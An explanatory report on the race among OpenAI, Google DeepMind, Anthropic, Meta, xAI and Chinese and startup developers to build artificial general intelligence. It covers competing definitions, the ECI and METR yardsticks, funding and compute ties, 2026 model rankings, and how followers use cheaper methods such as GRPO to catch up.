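# The competition among technology firms, startups and agent developers to reach artificial general intelligence

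## What AGI means and how the competition to build it began

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike one that can only play chess or read X-rays. Several companies say they are trying to build it. The best known include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic, whose chief executive prefers the phrase "powerful AI". DeepSeek, in China, states the same aim. These companies compete for researchers, chips and customers, and more than once a launch by one has led another to change its plans within days.

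Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper to describe systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Legg later co-founded DeepMind and still argues with colleagues and critics about what the term should mean.

### A disputed finish line

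OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, a system qualifies if it does most paid work better than people do, without someone steering it, even if there is plenty of other work it can't do.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a more demanding definition of AGI. In an interview with CMSWire, he described a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", including the highest levels of human achievement. He said that a technique that lets a model keep changing as it learns is still missing. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that in February 2026 he proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity.

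Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, distinguishes between "minimal AGI" and "full AGI". According to The Decoder's account of his framework, minimal AGI is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of cognitive tasks, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and is close to what Hassabis means by "AGI". Legg expects three to six years between the two. A system meets his test for minimal AGI if it passes a broad suite of ordinary human tasks and teams of people with full access to it then spend months looking for a weak point without finding one.

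OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much the choice of definition matters. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave it and five other models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Under OpenAI's charter, this counts against the model because research is economically valuable work and the people who hold the job do it better, though one employer is a small sample of "most" work. Under Legg's lower bar, it hardly counts, because the typical person couldn't do a research job at Epoch either. If Legg's teams searched for months and found no ordinary task the model couldn't do, it would be a minimal AGI, but it would still fall short of the charter's definition and Hassabis's stricter one.

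Some researchers have tried to replace the argument over what AGI means with a score. *A Definition of AGI* uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, and divides these into ten domains borrowed from a psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories, the same gap that bothers Hassabis.

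Others suspect that people change the definition of AGI when it suits them. Legg once wrote that he meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that humans can typically do, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this lowered the bar from what the two of them had publicly discussed a year before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI under-defined and wished everyone could agree that it had already gone by, so that they could discuss superintelligence instead. When CMSWire's interviewer asked Hassabis whether he agreed, he answered "absolutely not" and objected to making AGI a marketing term. OpenAI's guiding principles now put less emphasis on AGI than they did in 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

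Money has also depended on the answer. An October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest backer, required an independent expert panel to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

### How a company makes and runs a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Making one begins with pretraining. Engineers split an enormous body of text and other data into small pieces called tokens, and the model, a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a system with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to give useful answers.

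Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model tries a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. The method has brought the largest gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether code passes its tests or an answer is right. Developers find it much harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction, a recurring point in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the company's progress to both stages and to work on alignment, which means training a model to do what people intend.

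The company then has to run the model. Generating each token of an answer to a customer requires a calculation through all or a large part of the network, and a model that reasons at length before answering or works for hours as an agent produces a great many tokens.

All of this uses compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. The same kinds of chip can pretrain a model, run reinforcement learning or answer customers, but a chip doing one of these is unavailable for the others. The chips aren't perfectly interchangeable, because pretraining needs very many of them wired closely together, whereas serving customers can be spread across sites. Much of the compute used in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, which is the same operation as answering a customer. A company therefore has to decide week by week how to divide its existing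 chips between earning money from its present model and building the next one. OpenAI faced this problem in the spring of 2025, when an image generator inside ChatGPT became very popular. The company limited how much people could use the generator, and Altman warned that new releases would be delayed while it dealt with the shortage.

### Two yardsticks

Because there is no agreement on what counts as reaching AGI, people who follow the competition compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Epoch AI finds that a benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, after which every good model scores near the top and the test no longer shows which is better. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem.

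The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which in mid-2026 combined 41 benchmarks into one scale. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

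A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on the first and 25% on the second; at 150 it should score 59% and 72%. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

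Epoch estimates every C, D and α together, from the scores alone. It can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no tests, as long as other models took both sets. To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score close to either end gives little information about how capable the model is. Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) at 150. An index point therefore represents only one twentieth of the distance between those two models.

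A single score cannot show that a test is easy for people but hard for models, or that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, yet GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points lower in Hong's trial on real work. Google DeepMind, one of the competitors, funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, and some of DeepMind's safety researchers helped write it. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses this and describes the index itself as Epoch's independent product.

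The second yardstick uses a more natural unit, human working time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, calls it the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to complete most of them while being timed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times. An agent, here a model running in a loop with tools, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

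GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved roughly a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that horizons were about a fifth as long at a stricter standard of 80% reliability.

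People often misread this measure. It reflects how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish much faster. Nor does an eight-hour horizon mean that a model can do a day of somebody's job. The human testers started each task without knowing the project, like a new hire, and someone who knew it would have been quicker. The figure also varies greatly with the kind of work. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times below those for software, and guessed that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

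The exact values are also uncertain, and became more so as models caught up with the hardest tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the result to eight or twenty hours (*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that staff had to judge by hand.

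The time horizon is decent evidence of the pace of AI progress but poor evidence of which of two similar models is ahead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between one person and another, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that can't be tested without more data.

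### Moves and countermoves, 2010 to 2025

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few serious researchers would admit to working on AGI. Google bought it in January 2014. The purchase alarmed Musk and some others in Silicon Valley, who didn't want one company to own the technology. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December, Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit.

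Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018, shortly before OpenAI published its charter. In the charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and made the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI also committed itself to staying at the cutting edge of capabilities, because it believed advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. The charter therefore gave OpenAI a reason to keep competing, while its promise to stop depended on a judgement about who was close to AGI and on whose definition of AGI was used.

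OpenAI needed more money than donors would give to stay at the forefront of AI research, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. Around the end of 2020, its vice president of research, Dario Amodei, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues after disagreements about the company's direction, including its approach to safety. In 2021 they founded a rival developer, Anthropic.

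Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it, partly for fear of speeding up the competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Within weeks, managers at Google had declared a "code red" and were moving staff onto AI products. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the network design underneath ChatGPT, and the company had its own conversational model, which it had been reluctant to release. Waiting had become riskier because a rival product might now draw people away from Google's search engine. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023. In March, Anthropic released Claude on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Google merged its two main AI laboratories under Hassabis in April.

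Musk returned to the field in March 2023, when he incorporated xAI. Later that month he signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had grown out of a hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. OpenAI had first shown o1 only four months earlier. R1 was also open-weight, so anyone could download its parameters and run it. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether frontier AI needed so many of its chips. Altman called the new competitor invigorating and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

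By the end of 2025, Google and OpenAI had reversed their positions of 2022. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November to excellent benchmark results, and on 1 December Altman told his staff that OpenAI was in a "code red" of its own. The company put improving ChatGPT ahead of its plans for advertising and for shopping and health agents. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, at most partly in response to Google. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra resources had helped but that the model had been in preparation for many months.

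## The leading developers and how far apart they are

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the three strongest public models. Meta and xAI are further back, though both came close to the front for a while in the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic are entrants, companies that investors funded to build AI, while Google and Meta are incumbents whose advertising profits long predate chatbots. xAI began as an entrant but became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, in February 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI. Several Chinese developers and newer American laboratories are also near the frontier.

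### What the five developers want and what they own

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its best public model is GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends for a customer's hardest projects. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol is for everyday work. OpenAI's main asset is ChatGPT, which lets it reach an enormous public directly. The company has never owned data centres on Google's scale and rents most of its compute from larger companies.

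Anthropic says its purpose is to help the world get safely through the transition to transformative AI. On 9 November 2026 it introduced its best general model, Claude Fable 5.2, along with Claude Mythos 5.2, which only customers verified for specialised cybersecurity and biomedical work can use (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). Anthropic has no search engine, social network or phone operating system to distribute Claude through, and it too depends heavily on other companies' chips. Its strengths are its researchers and its business selling coding tools to other firms.

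Hassabis has long described Google DeepMind's plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Google's best public model is Gemini 4 Neon. Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) presented it on 18 November as frontier-level intelligence for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. It was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google owns more of what it needs than any other developer. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, runs them in its own data centres and can put Gemini into Search, Android, YouTube and Gmail. But it has had trouble keeping staff. In August 2026, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reported an exodus of top AI staff that included Google's chief scientist.

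Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, promises "superintelligence for everyone". He reorganised Meta's AI work after its Llama 4 model disappointed people in 2025. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort. Meta's most capable public models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, came out in October 2026. The company reaches billions of people through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and its advertising profits have paid for a very large stock of chips.

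Musk founded xAI with the stated aim of understanding the universe. SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 on 21 September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). By 10 November the next model, Grok 4.8, had finished pretraining, and Musk was planning a limited rollout. xAI has giant data centres, the posts and users of the social network X, and engineers on loan from SpaceX's satellite business. SpaceX also agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, a popular coding tool, which brought in many programmers as users.

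These aims don't specify when the competition would end. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* looked for a definition of "winning" from all five developers except Meta and found none.

Owning the most data and compute has not been a good guide to who leads. Early in 2026, *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, ranked the five developers on models, data, compute, talent and how far they had automated their own research. Google had the best average and came first for both data and compute, where Anthropic came last. The report still picked Anthropic to lead at the end of the year, because it gave more weight to talent and automated research, where it ranked Anthropic first. That pick looks good in December, but it was one person's judgement, and a single correct forecast is weak support for the weights behind it. Still, a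 company with money can get compute from others, even from a competitor. xAI, which the report ranked second for compute, now rents some of it to Anthropic.

### Rivals that fund and supply each other

The competition is only partly between incumbents and startups, because the incumbents paid for much of what the startups built. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned about 14% of Anthropic by early 2025, without voting rights or a board seat. Microsoft, which first invested $1 billion in OpenAI, held a stake of roughly 27% by October 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, so both companies have backed both of the leading startups.

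Much of the money that cloud companies invest in AI developers comes back to them as payment for compute. Compute is a frontier developer's largest expense, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the three biggest clouds, data centres whose capacity other companies rent. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that some earlier deals required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. When Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of compute from Azure. That is six times the most Microsoft promised to invest, so the rest has to come from customers or other investors.

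An entrant gets a sales channel, as well as chips years before its revenue could pay for them. Businesses can buy Claude through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, often alongside services they already use. The cloud company gets a very large customer, a share in the entrant's rising value and a popular model to sell. Amazon and Google benefit in another way because both design chips to compete with Nvidia's, and other customers are more likely to trust a chip that a frontier developer trains on. Amazon built a cluster of several hundred thousand of its Trainium chips for Anthropic, and in October 2025 Google agreed to give Anthropic access to up to a million TPUs.

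Under its deal with Anthropic, Google can earn money when a business chooses Claude over Gemini. This makes losing a customer less costly for Google, but it doesn't obviously slow any developer down, because the deal also gives Anthropic the hardware to train its next model.

The ties between Microsoft and OpenAI have also loosened. The October 2025 agreement ended Microsoft's right of first refusal on OpenAI's compute orders, and within a week OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. The agreement also gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Microsoft has since set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, while continuing to sell products that run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Amazon trains a family of models called Nova. Neither Microsoft's nor Amazon's models have been contenders for first place, so both companies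 matter to this competition mainly as compute providers and shareholders.

Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer in the race, including Google's cloud business, and has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It also publishes open-weight models, which compete somewhat with its customers' products but give people a reason to buy more chips. A developer switching to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips is a bigger threat to Nvidia than any rival model. On 1 December, Nvidia unveiled a computing system for satellites, designed with SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX and NVIDI Unveil Kyber Galaxy*.

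Elon Musk's SpaceX supplies a large amount of computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of the companies he is trying to overtake. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) cites a New York Times investigation that put Anthropic's rent at about $3.1 billion a month. A regulatory filing from June set Google's fee at $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, though either side can leave on 90 days' notice after 2026. SpaceX's AI division reportedly brings in more than half of the company's revenue. Google has also held shares in SpaceX since 2015.

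### The scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on new models, combines about ten benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November 2026 with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 61. Google's slightly older Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta was well behind, with a score of 44 for the standard version of Muse Wonder, not Muse Wonder Full.

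Fable 5.2's three-point lead over Astra is small. Users can choose how much computation a model uses on a problem, and Fable 5.2 reaches 65 only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, it ties with Astra at 62, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The leaders differ more in cost. In a separate test of coding agents, Artificial Analysis gave Neon 59 points at an average of $6.86 per task and Fable 5.2, again one setting below its maximum, 58 points at $15.47.

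Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its index, so scores can be compared only within the same edition. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, had 64.9 points when Artificial Analysis (2026) first scored it in June. It had 60 in July, 62 in August and 50 in September, when the company moved to a newer version of one test and added another test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a fixed scale and suits this purpose better. The table gives each developer's best score as Epoch AI listed it in mid-2026, before any of the current leading models came out.

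| Developer | Best-scoring model | Released in 2026 | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.3 | 158.4 to 170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 161.0 | 158.2 to 169.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 155.1 | 152.5 to 163.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 154.6 | 151.1 to 162.4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April | 148.9 | 146.2 to 155.3 |

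According to Epoch AI, five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. If that still held in June, OpenAI's best model could handle tasks a little over twice as long as Google's could, and five or six times as long as xAI's could. The uncertainty intervals are wide, and only xAI's does not overlap with those of the two leaders.

The same scores can also express the gaps in months. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta came out in April 2026 and scored a point below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August, so xAI was about eight months behind. Meta's Muse Spark, also from April, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro from December, so Meta was about four months behind. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was within a point of the best available model when it came out in February, but Google fell six points behind by June because OpenAI and Anthropic released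 better models and it did not. A gap measured on any one date therefore partly reflects which companies have released a model recently.

### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* added that the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

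The Decoder offers two explanations. GPT-4 may have been an exceptional model that took rivals a long time to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since, with smaller improvements arriving more often. Both can be true. If companies release a slightly better model every few weeks instead of a much better one every year, the lead will change more often even if no company is advancing faster.

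The count also overstates the rivalry between companies, because it tracks changes in the top model. Between December 2025 and April 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro each set a new high on Epoch's scores, but all four are OpenAI models, and the leading company did not change. Some of the changes were also too small to be sure of. GPT-5.3 Codex beat Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day, by 0.3 points, and each score had an uncertainty interval about ten points wide.

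Seven weeks is therefore a fair estimate of how long a model stays first, but it says little about how long a company does.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Public rankings cover only released models, and every developer has newer ones. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so its lead may have been longer than the year Epoch measured.

A more recent case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own and that selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs. The public had no access to a model of that class until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. For most of the time in between, GPT-5.5 Pro was the top public model on Epoch's index. Anyone comparing public models in May would have compared it with Claude Opus 4.7, not Mythos Preview.

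Release doesn't close the gap entirely. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra guardrails on risky questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training a model on another's outputs. When a question triggers a guardrail, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers using Anthropic's developer interface got a refusal unless they switched the fallback on, and had to decide whether to count the refusal as a failure. Either way, the published score measured a product with its guardrails, and nobody outside the company could independently test Mythos 5 without them.

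OpenAI also holds models back. It limits GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, to approved security customers. Governments can also restrict access to models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Fable and Mythos were restricted for nearly three weeks in June over security concerns, and letters from the US commerce secretary helped enforce the restriction.

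Nobody outside the companies can say how large the gap is now. The known cases range from about two months to seven. The gap probably favours the leaders, because only they have models that they or a government consider too dangerous for general release. Axios gave this as a reason to doubt that others had caught up in August. But Meta, Google and xAI have unreleased models too, and a follower's next model can turn out better than outsiders expect, as Google's did in the autumn.

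### Three leaders or five

By one account, the field narrowed to two or three companies in 2026; by another, Google, Meta and xAI recovered. Each account was right for a few weeks, but by December the positions of Google, Meta and xAI had diverged.

Google fell behind its rivals and then recovered. In January its Gemini 3 Pro was close behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic in The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. By early September its best public model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's index. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) recounted that the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google's chief executive had promised for June, still hadn't appeared, and that Meta's Wang was mocking Google on X. Two months later Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, until Fable 5.2 passed it. Google had kept its chips, data centres and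 cash throughout the summer, and its tenth place was poor evidence that it could no longer compete.

xAI's comeback was briefer. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) put Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in August, behind only Anthropic's models. It had gained five points on Grok 4.5 in about a month. Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would exceed all current models. Yet that same month he reportedly renamed a chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete" and shared data indicating that xAI was trailing. The data now look like the better guide. By September GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Grok 4.6 had matched, was six points behind the leaders. In November SpaceX disbanded the 60-person team behind its image and video generator, and Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He expected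 Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Anthropic had released the stronger Fable 5.2 the day before.

Meta has competed better with its cheap models than with its most capable ones. In September its Muse Spark 1.3 was five points behind the leaders on the Intelligence Index, ahead of every model Google had at the time. In November its Muse Wonder scored 44, which was 21 points behind. A Meta employee had told Axios in August that the company still felt behind in both performance and development. But Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies with models on the index's cost frontier, where no competitor offers a higher score at the same or a lower cost per task. Meta charges ten cents per million input tokens for Muse Ember, which is meant to do repetitive work while a larger model plans. Cheap models could make a good business, but they are weaker evidence that Meta is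 close to building AGI.

Three is therefore the better count for December 2026, though not a stable one. In mid-July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six laboratories with a model above 50 points, up from two in early June. The third-place model came from Moonshot, a Chinese company. Most of the increase came from models launched within the same two weeks. Anthropic kept first place throughout, but its lead shrank from four points to one.

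## How new companies and followers get near the frontier

Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index in July, is one of many developers that compete with far less compute than the leaders. Some bet on a technique they think the leaders neglect. Others reproduce the leaders' advances soon after they appear, train on the output of the leaders' models, or do both.

### A billion dollars for a different idea

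Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025. He thinks large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence. In December he co-founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs) in Paris. The company had no product when it raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, or seed round, in March 2026. The backers included Jeff Bezos's investment firm, Nvidia and Samsung. They valued the company at $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, so they received a stake of about 23%.

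In remarks to Wired, repeated in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, LeCun said he expected language models to become more useful wherever writing code helps, but not to reach human-level intelligence. He argues that they learn mostly from text and don't build up a lasting memory of what happens to them. AMI wants to build world models instead. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions, so the system can compare several plans before it acts.

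AMI starts from the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design LeCun proposed in 2022. Suppose a model is learning from a video of a car on a tree-lined road. If it has to predict every pixel of the next few seconds, it wastes much of its capacity on the leaves, whose movements nobody can predict. JEPA instead predicts a summary, which can leave out the leaves and keep the car's position and speed. One network summarizes the earlier frames as a list of numbers and does the same for the later frames. A second network predicts the later list from the earlier one, and training reduces the error. The training procedure also has to prevent the first network from giving every frame the same summary, which would make the predictions perfect but useless.

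Google DeepMind works on world models as well as language models, so even if LeCun is right about world models, AMI will face a competitor with far more compute. AMI's seed round would cover about ten days of the rent that Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX.

AMI will also need patient investors. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that a company starting from fundamental research can't release a product in three months and have revenue in six. AMI doesn't expect to sell anything for about five years. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that LeCun was still arguing against language models at a conference in July. Outsiders have little information to judge AMI's progress. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story, named AMI as a leading example of the field's secrecy.

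Other founders have raised as much on their reputations, but their companies have still lost senior people to the leading firms. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 investors had put in about $3 billion and valued the company at $32 billion. That summer its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines in 2025. One of her co-founders left for Meta that October, and two more returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

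Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, and its weights are open so that customers can adapt it to their own work, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor's blog. A day later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which is almost three times as large. Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in October 2025 with Nvidia among its investors, also set out to build open-weight models in the United States. Thinking Machines and Reflection are betting that businesses want an American model they can control, which doesn't require a new kind of AI. Their closest competitors are Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

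### Following with a tenth of the compute

In early 2024 Chinese developers depended heavily on Meta's LLaMA, an open-weight American model. Industry insiders quoted in The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* thought China was at least a year behind, and one investor put the gap at two to three years. Now Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) design and train their own large models. They still have much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

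Following is cheaper than leading because many experiments fail. Developers spend most of their compute on experiments rather than the final training run, and a follower can skip some of those experiments once it knows that a method works. Followers can sometimes get close with little more than that knowledge. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

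Scarcity of chips also gives followers a reason to find cheaper methods. DeepSeek developed one for reinforcement learning, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An older method trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how well each attempt ought to go. GRPO does without that network. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each score with the others:

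advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts at a maths problem succeed and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

Kimi K3 saves compute in another way, by storing a great deal of knowledge but using only part of it in each calculation. Its 2.8 trillion parameters include 896 smaller networks, called experts, and only 16 of them work on a given request, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Moonshot also says two design changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning extra compute and data into capability.

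Companies can also use chips in other countries. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, train models in South-East Asian data centres to get around American limits on Nvidia chips in China.

Releasing the weights helps a follower win users even when it lacks the chips to serve them, because customers can run the model on their own hardware or use it through a cloud company. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it released open weights. But Alibaba has shown signs of moving back towards closed models, and Meta, once the best-known advocate of open weights, has hesitated too.

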